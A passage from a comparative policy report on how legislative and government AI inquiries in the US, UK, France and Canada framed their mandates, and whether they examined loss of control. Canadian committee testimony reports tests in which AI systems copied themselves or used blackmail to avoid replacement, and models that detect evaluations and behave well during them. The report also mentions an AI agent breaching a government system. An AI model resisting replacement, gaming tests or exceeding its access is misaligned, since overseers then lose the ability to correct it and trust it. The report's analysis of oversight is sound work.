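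At the last hearing, in September 2024, former OpenAI employee William Saunders warned that nobody knew how to make sure AGI would be safe and under control. This report counts both risks as examined at the hearings.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, which had 21 witnesses and lasted 15 hours. She sorted passages of testimony into themes and found three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

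- **AI will bring tremendous benefits.** Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification.
- **AI is inevitable.** A witness from the chipmaker NVIDIA and Senator Cory Booker both used the image of a genie that had left its bottle. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."
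- **American AI serves American values.** Witnesses and senators contrasted the American approach with China's, which made strict regulation look foreign.

The second assumption, that nobody can stop AI development, matters most for loss of control, because a committee that accepts it has little reason to ask when development should stop. IBM's Christina Montgomery made a related argument for "precision regulation" of particular uses and no regulation of the technology itself. Such rules would largely leave out a developer's internal work, as the Australian Senate's 2024 terms did.

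At the first hearing, Altman suggested that a new agency should license the most capable systems. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed licensing advanced general-purpose models. Two years later they introduced a bill for government testing of advanced AI, which listed loss of control among the dangers to assess. Leach is therefore less convincing when she writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. The hearings had no mandate on frontier risk and led to no full report, but Blumenthal and Hawley used the evidence to develop stronger proposals than any in the roadmap.

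Leach quotes examples of the three assumptions but does not count how often each came up, so her study can't show how dominant they were. Her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry should also be treated cautiously. She counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants in the text, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, describing eight simply as "Tech Industry" and another five as having mixed or former ties to it.

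The appendix includes professors, media executives and a state election official, but no trade union or civil rights organisation. Unions were better represented at the Insight Forums, where Miller counts 13 people from unions among the 127 at the first seven. Leach argues that the hearings neglected people whom AI was already harming, such as older Americans targeted by automated scams. This is a fair criticism of the witness list, but a weaker argument against discussing future systems, which she regards mostly as hype. Her description of AI models as machines that copy patterns and do not learn would not have prepared a committee for an AI agent that breaks into a government website by itself.

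### The House task force

In February 2024 the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created a task force with 12 members from each party. They asked it how Congress could keep America leading the world in AI innovation, while considering what guardrails might be appropriate against current and emerging threats. This is an adoption framing because it puts American leadership first. The mandate did not mention loss of control, though "emerging threats" was broad enough to include it.

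The task force consulted more than 100 experts and reported that December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Its 15 chapters covered:

- **Government and law:** government use of AI, federal preemption of state law, data privacy, civil rights, and national security
- **Technology:** research and standards, open and closed systems, content authenticity, intellectual property, and energy and data centres
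- **The economy:** education and the workforce, small business, agriculture, healthcare, and financial services

The House task force's report had a chapter on agriculture but none on frontier risk. In the most relevant chapter, on open and closed systems, the task force found limited evidence for restricting open models and recommended that the government keep monitoring their risks. The national security chapter was largely about how the armed forces could use AI. Frontier risk therefore counts as mentioned in the report, and loss of control had no finding or recommendation of its own.

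This happened even though the task force's leaders had heard of the problem. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair, had a graduate degree in AI. Australia's David Pocock had similarly failed to get an AI safety centre into a committee's main report, but Lieu, unlike Pocock, was leading the inquiry.

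The task force's method probably mattered more than anyone's private views. It took an incremental approach, preferred to leave regulation to the existing agencies for each sector, and needed both parties to agree in an election year. As in Australia, this left no agency responsible for loss of control, because that risk doesn't belong to any one sector. The list of chapters shows the same preference for regulation by sector, but it is hard to say whether the founding announcement shaped the list or the two just came from the same people.

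### The AI Action Plan

President Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 had the plainest adoption framing of the four texts. It set a government policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. The order linked dominance to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

The request for public comment came two weeks later and kept closely to the order. Officials asked which policies would sustain American dominance and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. They suggested about 20 topics, starting with chips, data centres and energy. Risks, technical and safety standards, and national security came further down the list, and loss of control was not on it. Respondents could, however, address any relevant AI policy topic.

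Commenters could therefore write about AI safety, but had good reason to present it as a matter of national strength. Anthropic's comment recommended that the government build up its ability to test American and foreign models for national security risks, a frontier safety measure described in terms that an administration seeking dominance could accept.

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of it was about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American AI. But it also warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it called for the government to work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. This report therefore counts frontier risk as examined in both the plan and its recommendations.

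Testing survived partly because national security was in the order from the start. An official could argue that a country does not dominate AI if an enemy can use its models to build a weapon. Testing was also easier to keep because the government already had people doing it and the plan did not require companies to take part. In June the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name but keeping the tests for cyber and weapons risks. The plan put this centre in charge of the new evaluations.

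Like the British MPs' appeal to national security in 2023, this reasoning suits misuse better than loss of control. The plan came closest to loss of control in a passage on research. It acknowledged that even developers poorly understand how frontier models work inside, which contradicts what Casado had told the Senate 19 months earlier. It proposed a programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust, because unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Loss of control counts only as mentioned, since the plan did not describe a system that resists its operators. But research on control is much of what Bengio had asked the Senate for in December 2023. The plan named this research, though its aim was American dominance, while the senators had left it out of their own plan despite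 holding a forum on the subject.

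## Government commissions on AI opportunity in the United Kingdom, France and Canada, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2025, the governments of France, the United Kingdom and Canada each appointed advisers to work out how their country could benefit from AI. Only the Canadian government included safety as a theme, and the advice it published on safety was mostly about public trust, privacy and accountability. In the same months, a committee of Canadian MPs heard detailed evidence on AI systems escaping human control, under a motion that mentioned neither safety nor advanced AI.

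| | United Kingdom | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2025 |
| Advisers | Matt Clifford, with civil servants | Two co-chairs and 13 other members | 28 members |
| Time taken | Just under six months | Six months | A 30-day "sprint" |
| Evidence | Research and interviews | Hearings and a public consultation | Members' own networks and a public consultation |
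| Result | 50 recommendations | 25 proposals | 32 separate reports, then a national strategy |

### Four questions for Matt Clifford

Three weeks after Labour won the 2024 election, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The terms of reference, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), asked for a roadmap to "capture the opportunities of AI to enhance growth and productivity". They told Clifford to consider how Britain could:

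- build an AI sector that can compete globally
- adopt AI to raise growth and productivity, and to help deliver the government's five missions
- use AI to improve people's dealings with the state, and encourage its use across the economy
- strengthen the "enablers" of adoption, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulatory reforms

The mandate is framed entirely around adoption. Its terms do not mention safety or risk, and they mention regulation only as something to reform so that more people adopt AI. They contain no catch-all clause, and the mandate does not cover frontier risk or loss of control.

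The terms provided for interviews with experts from industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society, but not for a public call for evidence. Australia's safety groups could write to the Senate's adoption inquiry that year without an invitation, whereas a British group with the same concerns had no formal way to contribute unless Clifford or his officials chose to interview it.

Clifford already knew about frontier risk because he had represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit. He went from a safety mandate to an adoption mandate in less than a year. His change of subject is good evidence that a mandate can direct an adviser's work, though ministers also chose him for the second job knowing what they wanted from it.

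The government published the plan on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford urged Britain to be an "AI maker, not just an AI taker". According to the government's summary, the 50 recommendations were meant to grow the AI sector, drive adoption across the economy, and improve products and services. Clifford Chance's *Unpacking the UK's AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that ministers endorsed all 50 and scheduled most of the immediate steps for the following 12 months.

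The plan recommended that the government continue to support and expand the AI Safety Institute, including its research on evaluating models. Frontier risk has its own recommendation and therefore counts as examined, but only barely, because Clifford was asking the government to continue something it was already doing. The recommendation did not single out loss of control.

### Division of labour or omission?

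Kyle's foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* suggests that the government saw safety as separate work already under way. He wrote that Britain had a responsibility to lead in seizing AI's opportunities, "as we have done on AI safety". A plan can reasonably cover data centres and procurement and leave the study of dangerous models to another public body, provided that body does it competently.

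There are also practical reasons to separate safety work from adoption work. Testing a model for deception takes different skills from helping a hospital buy software. A safety body that also has to promote AI may hesitate to publish bad news about it. And in a combined plan, the more popular subject can crowd out the other, as jobs and copyright did in the Australian Senate's report.

Clifford's terms left out loss of control, but the British institute covered it. In December 2025, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, it warned that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". A peer quoted this passage in the House of Lords the next month (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The omission from Clifford's terms therefore does not show that the British government was ignoring loss of control.

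Adoption had stronger standing than safety. Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed Clifford's recommendations and wrote in his foreword to the UK government's response that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast". The institute had researchers and a budget but no legal power to obtain a model or stop its release. When the new government set out its legislative plans in the King's Speech of July 2024, it promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but two years later the AI minister was still telling MPs that the voluntary system worked.

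Questions that involve both adoption and safety are the most likely to be overlooked. If the plan succeeded and a British company became able to train frontier models, someone would have to decide what the company must prove before training one, and whether it could use the model on its own code before outside testing. Clifford's terms of reference covered how to build a competitive sector but not what limits to place on it. The institute could test the company's models but had no authority to set these conditions.

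It was therefore sensible to leave research on frontier risk to the institute. But Clifford's terms of reference also omitted the effect of a growth policy on that risk, and no other body had the job of examining that effect. One item requiring him to identify which proposals would need new safeguards could have filled this gap.

### France's AI Commission and the fear of catastrophe

The French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced an Artificial Intelligence Commission in September 2023 to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution". Its proposals had to be operational, realistic and ambitious, and based on a long-term, global and objective vision, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »* from CASD, a French service that gives researchers secure access to data.

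The commission's mandate is framed around adoption because it puts national leadership first, and it does not mention frontier risk or loss of control. The words "long-term" still let the commission look further ahead than the House of Lords committee, which had chosen that summer to focus mainly on the next three years.

The co-chairs were Anne Bouverot, board chair of the École normale supérieure, a leading university, and the economist Philippe Aghion. The other members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity. No commission member of similar prominence believed that it does. LeCun had shared a Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both took the danger seriously, so it mattered which prizewinner was appointed.

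The French Artificial Intelligence Commission delivered its report, *AI* (2024), to President Macron on 13 March 2024. The introduction presents the technology as familiar. One heading states that AI "is nothing new: it dates back to the 1950s", and another that AI tools are already everywhere in society. The commission warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism. It expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth, and did not think AI would replace people in the next few years.

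These answers address an economist's worries more than Bengio's. The field's age is also a weak reason for calm, because a 70-year-old field can still produce something new, and the commission itself described generative AI as a major turning point. Its reassurance about the next few years may have been sound, but Borne had asked for a long-term view.

The commission did propose a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems, along with an international fund for AI in the public interest, according to a summary republished by the newsletter Dr. AI. The organization could reduce frontier risk. An international evaluator is better placed than a national one to address loss of control, since a French agency could do little about a model trained in California, but it would depend on the United States and China joining. France could carry out the rest of the plan on its own, including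 public investment of €5 billion a year for five years.

The French parliamentary office for science and technology held a hearing with both of the commission's co-chairs on 26 March 2024, less than two weeks after they delivered the report (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). This gave parliamentarians an early chance to ask about anything the commission had left out.

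The case for a division of labour was weaker in France than in Britain. France had no AI safety institute until January 2025, so no part of its government was clearly responsible for dangers that the commission passed over. The European Union filled part of the gap with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Parliament approved the Act on the day the commission delivered its report. France could leave those rules to the EU, but it still had to decide its position on them.

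### Canada's task force and its safety theme

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, launched an AI Strategy Task Force on 26 September 2025, according to CADE's *Canada launches AI Strategy Task Force and opens public consultation* (2025). The government wanted a new national strategy to "position Canada at the forefront" of the AI revolution, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*. This is again an adoption framing, and it is almost what Borne had asked for two years earlier.

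The difference is in the list of themes. The innovation department, in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, assigned the 28 members to eight of them:

| Theme | Members |
|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 |
| Adoption across industry and governments | 3 |
| Commercialization | 3 |
| Scaling Canadian companies and attracting investment | 4 |
| Building safe AI systems and public trust in AI | 4 |
| Education and skills | 4 |
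| Infrastructure | 3 |
| Security | 3 |

A quarter of the members thus worked on safety or security, a large share for a body meant to make a country more competitive. Critics still thought the balance was wrong. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told CKOM that the membership was "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies". She later wrote in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government's focus areas gave regulation only "a rather offhand nod".

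The members were to consult their own networks, which is quick but tends to reach people who think about the same things. The government also asked the public 26 questions between 1 and 31 October. Three came under the safety theme: how to build public trust while addressing AI's risks, which standards and rules would make AI products trustworthy, and how to get citizens and businesses to promote responsible use. Three more, under security, covered emerging threats, infrastructure protection, and AI's uses in defence.

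Respondents could have raised loss of control under "emerging security risks" or under the risks that AI technologies "present", but none of these questions is specifically about it. The safety questions concern products and the people who buy them, so they don't cover a model that escapes during training, before it becomes a product. On the scale used for the other inquiries, frontier risk and loss of control both count as absent from the mandate, although it mentions "safe AI systems".

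### What the advisers made of safety

Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media, technology and democracy, was one of the four members assigned to the safety theme. His *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* set out three priorities: the safety of citizens, the integrity of the information people rely on, and democratic legitimacy. He thought Canada could deal with most of them through two laws, an amended privacy law and an Online Harms Act amended to cover AI platforms. Both laws would mostly cover dealings between a company and its users, so they would do little about a developer's unreleased models.

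Joelle Pineau raised the same theme. In 2023, as a research executive at Meta, she complained to the British science committee about the attention given to human-like AI. By 2025 she was chief AI officer at Cohere, Canada's main developer of language models. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* quotes her advice that "we must aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" about AI, because a backlash would waste many of the country's investments. On that view, distrust is one of the dangers a safety policy should address.

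Sam Ramadori was the member most likely to raise loss of control. He was co-president of LawZero, the non-profit whose researcher would warn the British human rights committee about catastrophe a few months later. Ramadori was on the security theme, but The Logic reported his advice on industry. He said Canada should overhaul procurement and business leaders should be told they were "at risk of completely losing to AI-driven foreign competitors". He had previously run an AI start-up and struggled to sell to Canadian customers. Although he came from a safety laboratory, he evidently had strong views on adoption, which the mandate called for.

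Members were also divided over how, or even whether, Canada should regulate AI (Hemmadi, 2026). Industry groups preferred light regulation, while academics wanted legislation immediately. Canada had already failed to pass an AI law in the previous parliament. A member who wanted rules for superintelligence would have been proposing them before members had agreed on whether to regulate AI at all.

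### From 64,600 responses to a strategy

More than 11,300 people and organisations answered the public consultation, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). They gave over 64,600 responses to individual questions, and ISED received nearly 300 further submissions. The government published its summary on 2 February 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The summary's passages on safe AI cover certification, independent audits, clear labelling, bias, privacy, lost jobs and the environment. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear, and the word "control" usually refers to Canadian control of data, computing or intellectual property. In the passage closest to the idea of losing control of AI, non-government organisations called for secure, nationally governed models and "threat containment policies".

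This doesn't prove that few people raised the subject. The department used four language models to sort the responses into themes, had human reviewers check the results, and drafted parts of the summary from the output. Grouping answers by common theme tends to leave out rare ones, even when they are serious. Outside researchers had suggested ways to find "meaningful minority opinions", and the department released the full responses, so anyone can look for anything the summary left out. The department cautioned that its conclusions did not give a detailed picture of the responses.

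Some 160 academics, lawyers and civil society organisations signed a letter objecting to the consultation's short timeline, "predetermined framing" and emphasis on business interests. An MP read part of it to Solomon at a House of Commons ethics committee hearing on 5 February. Solomon replied that AI had let officials analyse the responses in eight days instead of eight months, and that people could read all the responses (House of Commons ethics committee hearing transcripts). His answer did not address the choice of questions, which the letter had also criticised.

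The government published its strategy, "AI for All", later in 2026. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, protecting Canadians is the first of six pillars, but the main targets are still about adoption. The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent, and up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031.

Two commitments under the first pillar concern frontier AI. The government will spend C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks and evaluate models. The government will also work with frontier developers and other countries to protect Canadians from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". Frontier risk counts as examined because the strategy includes specific actions to address it. The pillar does not mention loss of control, although the institute could study it as an emerging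 risk.

The strategy's largest commitment on frontier safety did not come from the theme on safe systems, because Canada set up the institute in 2024, before it had a task force. Solomon told MPs in February that the government had already invested C$50 million in the institute, so it is unclear how much of the money is new.

The government justified the first pillar by arguing that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, a similar argument to the one the British business committee later made for its safety report. The strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and lists this figure alongside those on training and literacy as part of the country's "adoption gap". It identifies low literacy and low trust as the main constraints. Better training may well help people who distrust chatbots because of minor errors, but it is a poor answer to people who have read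 Bengio's warnings about AI. The government did not consider whether the half of Canadians who see AI as a threat might be right.

### The ethics committee's one-sentence motion

Nine days before Solomon launched the task force, the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics agreed to its own study of AI. Luc Thériault, of the Bloc Québécois, moved that it "assess artificial intelligence (AI), the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated", according to the House's published minutes. The full motion, which openparliament.ca reproduces, required at least four meetings, an appearance by the AI minister, a report to the House and a request for a government response.

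The motion names no particular harm and does not mention frontier AI, so it doesn't fit any of the four framings well. The word "challenges" suggests problems rather than gains, but the motion could have led to a study of chatbots and privacy.

At the first hearing, on 26 November 2025, Thériault said a statement by leading AI scientists that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority had led him to propose the study (House of Commons ethics committee, *Evidence*, 2025). "It blew me away," he said. He called it the "Statement on Superintelligence", but that document appeared in October 2025, after the committee had adopted his motion. The words he described come from the May 2023 statement, which probably prompted the study.

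Witnesses seem to have prepared their evidence in response to Thériault's speech more than to the text of his motion. The privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain told the committee that the motion "refers to artificial superintelligence", although its text does not. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quoted Thériault's remark that Canada should not unnecessarily slow technological development.

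| Hearing | Witnesses included |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Antoine Guilmain; Malo Bourgon |
| 1 December 2025 | Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company |
| 26 January 2026 | Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada |
| 2 February 2026 | Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks |
| 5 February 2026 | Evan Solomon, the AI minister |

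Four of these five hearings included a witness from an organisation concerned with AI safety, according to transcripts from the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee. The British business committee had heard no such witness in three hearings on the workforce.

Bourgon gave MPs much the same warning about extinction he had given the US Senate in 2023. Thériault asked him about tests in which AI systems had copied themselves or resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Bengio had told the Senate that a system with a harmful goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Bourgon said almost any goal would give a system those reasons, and a reason to stop people from changing the goal. Testing may not catch such behaviour, because models can increasingly detect tests and can behave well during them.

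He wanted governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict frontier AI development if they ever agreed to. Canada could not do this alone but could start the international conversation.

Guilmain was more cautious about new laws. He said he could not define superintelligence, and doubted that Parliament should put a moratorium on something it couldn't define. He preferred to look for gaps in existing law, and warned about the burden on small firms, such as a gym whose owner wants AI to track members' movements. That concern has little bearing on Bourgon's proposal, which would apply to the few companies with enormous data centres.

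Some members were sceptical. According to openparliament.ca, one Liberal described "extremely alarming testimony to the effect that the end of the world is coming" and asked a witness whether people in other countries were "equally fearmongering". The question shows that members who did not share Thériault's view were also aware of the subject. Frontier risk and loss of control both count as examined in the hearings.

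Solomon appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee on 5 February, after what Thériault said were ten requests. Thériault asked what he would do to manage superintelligence (*Evidence*, 2026). Solomon mentioned Hinton's and Bengio's concerns, said that Rich Sutton, another leading Canadian researcher, saw things slightly differently, and concluded that there was not much consensus. Thériault replied that experts agreed on the risk and disagreed only about whether humanity was playing Russian roulette with "one, two, or three bullets in the chamber". Thériault overstated the agreement, since LeCun and others reject the premise. But Solomon's answer was also weak, because disagreement among experts is a reason to prepare for several outcomes.

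Thériault finally asked whether Canada would support a pause and work with other countries on superintelligence. Solomon cited the C$50 million for the safety institute and did not answer either part. Other members asked him about an inaccurate tax chatbot, a subsidy for Cohere and electricity for data centres. As in Britain, the questions about loss of control came largely from one persistent member.

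Parliament may soon create a standing committee on AI. Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, reported cross-party interest in the idea. MPs would no longer have to study the technology separately in committees on industry, privacy and science. The same members would consider both adoption and safety and could ask how one affects the other, but the committee's choice of inquiries would matter more.

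### Did naming safety change the recommendations?

Canada's theme on safe systems guaranteed that four task force members would write about safety and that the public would answer questions on it. As a result, the task force's summary includes proposals for audits and certification. Clifford's terms did not guarantee any writing or public consultation on safety.

The difference is much smaller for frontier risk. Clifford recommended support for a national safety institute although he had not been asked to consider safety. Canada promised money for one in its strategy, after a consultation that included a theme on safety. Both governments already had an institute. France's commission had neither a safety theme nor an institute to support, but it proposed a world body to evaluate AI systems.

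The wording of the Canadian theme helps to explain this, because it joined "safe AI systems" to "public trust in AI", and trust depends on what people can see. Someone asked to improve trust will think of labels, privacy and fake images before how a model behaves in a laboratory. The strategy's most direct commitment on frontier models concerns cyber and national security threats, and the US AI Action Plan also kept model testing on security grounds. Security gave officials a more specific reason than trust did to examine what the most capable models can do.

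Other differences between the countries could account for some of this. Canada consulted a sceptical public in late 2025, when AI was more capable and more controversial than when Clifford started work. Respondents might have demanded audits and privacy laws whatever the themes were. Ministers who name safety in a mandate probably already care about it somewhat, so that concern, rather than the theme, may explain the policy that followed.

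A more specific mandate might have had more effect. The terms of reference for Australia's review of the Medicare breach described a model's "mis-aligned activity", and the officials who conducted the review recommended considering a duty to report misaligned behaviour. Canada could have asked its four safety advisers what the country should do if developers could not reliably control their most capable models. Even if Pineau and Owen had called the danger remote, the government would have had their reasons in writing.

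## Whether framing predicted attention to loss of control

Of the 16 inquiries in Australia, the UK, the US, France and Canada, nine had an adoption framing. One of those nine examined loss of control, compared with six of the other seven. The wording of the mandates may explain part of this large difference. But the inquiries also differed in who wrote their mandates, which is a slightly better predictor than framing of whether they examined loss of control.

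### The 16 inquiries compared

An inquiry counts as having examined loss of control if it scored "examined" for its hearings, report or recommendations. Private forums count as hearings. Written evidence does not count, because outsiders decide what to send.

| Inquiry | Mandate set by | Framing | Catch-all clause | Loss of control only mentioned in | Loss of control examined in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
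| US Insight Forums, 2023–24 | Senate majority leader | Adoption | None known | Mandate, report, recommendations | Written evidence, hearings |
| French AI Commission, 2023–24 | Prime minister | Adoption | None known | – | – |
| US House task force, 2024 | Party leaders | Adoption | None known | – | – |
| Australian Senate committee, 2024 | Senate | Adoption | No | Report | – |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2024–25 | Science secretary | Adoption | No | – | – |
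| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | President | Adoption | In the request for comments | Report | – |
| Canadian AI Strategy Task Force, 2025–26 | AI minister | Adoption | None known | – | – |
| UK business committee, workforce, 2026 | The committee | Adoption | None known | Hearings | – |
| Australian joint committee, 2026 | Both houses | Adoption | Possibly | Hearings | – |
| UK Commons science committee, 2022–24 | The committee | Harm list | None known | Report | Hearings |
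| UK Lords communications committee, 2023–24 | The committee | Harm list | None known | Mandate | Hearings, report |
| UK human rights committee, 2025–26 | The committee | Harm list | None known | – | Hearings |
| UK business committee, safety, 2026 | The committee | Safety | None known | – | Hearings, report, recommendations |
| Australian rapid review, 2026 | Government | Incident | No | Mandate, recommendations | – |
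| US "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–24 | The subcommittee | None fits | No written terms | – | Hearings |
| Canadian ethics committee, 2025–26 | The committee | None fits | No | – | Hearings |

Someone else could reasonably score either of two inquiries differently. The Commons science committee gets credit for the evidence two Oxford researchers gave at its January 2023 hearing. Australia's joint committee does not get credit, because its members mostly asked OpenAI about notification and monitoring.

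Catch-all clauses don't help explain which inquiries examined loss of control. Only the US AI Action Plan clearly had one, though the Australian joint committee may have had one too. Neither examined loss of control, while seven inquiries with no known catch-all clause did.

### How likely is the pattern by chance?

Fisher's exact test is the usual test for a table this small. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if framing made no difference and the totals stayed the same.

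Suppose, for illustration, that one of five adoption-framed inquiries and four of five safety-framed ones considered a risk. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten inquiries considered it. One of those ways includes no adoption-framed inquiries, and 25 include exactly one, since there are five ways to pick that inquiry and five ways to pick four of the safety-framed ones. Even a gap this wide would therefore arise by chance about one time in ten (one-sided probability 26/252, or about 0.10).

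Of the ten inquiries with an adoption or safety framing, only one was safety-framed, and two examined loss of control. The probability that the safety-framed inquiry would be among those two by chance is 0.20. With nine inquiries of one kind and one of the other, no result could have produced a probability below 0.10. The direct comparison between adoption and safety framings therefore can't settle whether framing predicted attention to loss of control.

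Comparing the adoption-framed inquiries with all the others gives a much smaller figure, about 0.006. Of the 11,440 ways to choose seven inquiries from 16, one includes no adoption-framed inquiry and 63 include exactly one, for a total of 64.

| Comparison | Adoption framing | Other inquiries | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined loss of control, against the safety-framed inquiry alone | 1 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0.20 |
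| Examined loss of control, against all others | 1 of 9 | 6 of 7 | 0.006 |
| Examined loss of control in a published report or plan | 0 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 0.09 |
| Examined any frontier risk, against all others | 7 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 0.30 |

The third comparison covers the 12 inquiries that led to a published report or plan. Its result is fragile because one more positive score among the four reports in the right-hand group would lower the probability from 0.09 to 0.02.

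Inquiries framed around adoption usually examined some frontier-risk topic, most often cyberattacks, weapons or the testing of advanced models. National security gave officials a reason to discuss those subjects even in a plan for economic growth. They had no similar reason to discuss loss of control, so an adoption framing seems to be associated with neglect of loss of control more than with neglect of severe dangers in general.

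The 0.006 figure is less reliable than it might seem. The original question was about adoption and safety framings, and the comparison with every other kind of mandate became attractive only once it was clear that just one inquiry had a safety framing. Whoever scores an inquiry's attention to loss of control also knows its framing, and that knowledge can influence close calls.

The 16 inquiries are also not a random sample. A committee that discusses superintelligence attracts press coverage and is easier to find than one that spends six months on facial recognition. If the table is missing harm-list inquiries that ignored loss of control, it overstates the share of harm-list inquiries that discussed it.

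The inquiries also influenced one another, whereas Fisher's test assumes they were independent. Stuart Russell gave evidence to the House of Lords and to two of the US Senate exercises, and Malo Bourgon gave evidence to both the Senate and Canadian MPs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed AI agents that had "accessed government systems" among the incidents that had damaged public trust in Britain. This probably refers to the Medicare breach, which dominated two of the Australian inquiries.

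One crude correction is to treat each country as a single case. In the UK, the US and Canada, inquiries without an adoption framing examined loss of control at a higher rate than inquiries with one. Australia and France allow no comparison, because none of Australia's inquiries examined loss of control and France had only one inquiry. If a difference in either direction were equally likely in each country, the chance of all three showing this pattern would be one in eight.

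### Who wrote the mandate

In eight of the inquiries, the legislators who ran the inquiry also wrote its mandate, and seven of these inquiries examined loss of control. None of the other eight inquiries did; their mandates came from a government, party leaders or a full chamber. The probability of that split arising by chance is 8/11,440, or about 0.0007, but this comparison was also made after the inquiries were scored and deserves the same suspicion.

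Authorship and framing overlap too much for the table to show which one predicted attention to loss of control. A higher authority wrote seven of the nine adoption mandates. Among the eight inquiries whose members wrote their own terms, one of the two with an adoption framing examined loss of control, as did all six of the others. A difference at least this large would occur by chance with probability 0.25. Among the nine adoption-framed inquiries, one of the two with self-written terms examined it and none of the other seven did, for which the corresponding probability is 0.22. The evidence for either factor is weak once the other is held constant.

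There are good reasons to think it matters who wrote the mandate. A committee that chooses its own subject can usually choose its witnesses too, and can hold another session after an alarming answer. An adviser appointed by a minister to write a growth plan is expected to deliver that plan. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, since loss of control came up most often in public hearings and several of the government exercises held none. Of the seven inquiries that examined loss of control, five did so in hearings but not in a report.

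### Dates, incidents and members

Attention to loss of control fell and then partly recovered. Four of the five inquiries that began before 2024 examined it, compared with none of the four that began between January 2024 and January 2025 and three of the seven that have begun since July 2025. All four inquiries in the middle period had adoption framings, which suggests that a political turn towards growth in those months led both to those framings and to the neglect of loss of control.

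Two Canadian inquiries began within days of each other in September 2025, so timing can't explain why their attention to loss of control differed. The task force, which had an adoption mandate, published almost nothing about it, while the ethics committee heard about it at length. In Britain, the human rights committee discussed superintelligence in December 2025, four months before the business committee began its workforce hearings, where loss of control got only a mention.

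The British business committee only mentioned loss of control in its first inquiry and examined it fully in its second, but its interest in the subject came before the new mandate. The safety report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also cited a speech that no earlier inquiry could have used. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke on 13 October, the day of the committee's hearing, about rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

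Australia provides the opposite comparison, between two inquiries with the same kind of framing two years apart. The 2024 Senate committee and the 2026 joint committee both had adoption mandates, and neither did more than mention loss of control. Their interest in other frontier risks did differ, but the Medicare breach explains that better than the wording of the mandates does.

The breach still drew little attention to loss of control itself, because the joint committee and the rapid review both concentrated on reporting and security. After an incident, legislators seem to ask about the part of the problem they can see.

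Individual members explain much of the attention to loss of control. In the Canadian ethics committee and the British workforce inquiry, most of it came from one persistent questioner in each. The interest of the Joint Committee on Human Rights began with its chair, Lord Alton. At the December hearing he quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI "would take off on its own", and told witnesses that the committee wondered what this would mean for the human race.

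That session was one of ten at which the Joint Committee on Human Rights took oral evidence. Its specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and the committee had a new chair by the time it reported. Both facts may help explain why the summary of its report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and remedies. But members' interests don't explain everything. One of the US House task force's co-chairs had signed a public statement about extinction, and the task force still made no finding on the subject.

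### Did worry come before the wording?

Legislators who already worry about loss of control may write safety mandates. The wording would then predict an inquiry's attention to loss of control without causing it.

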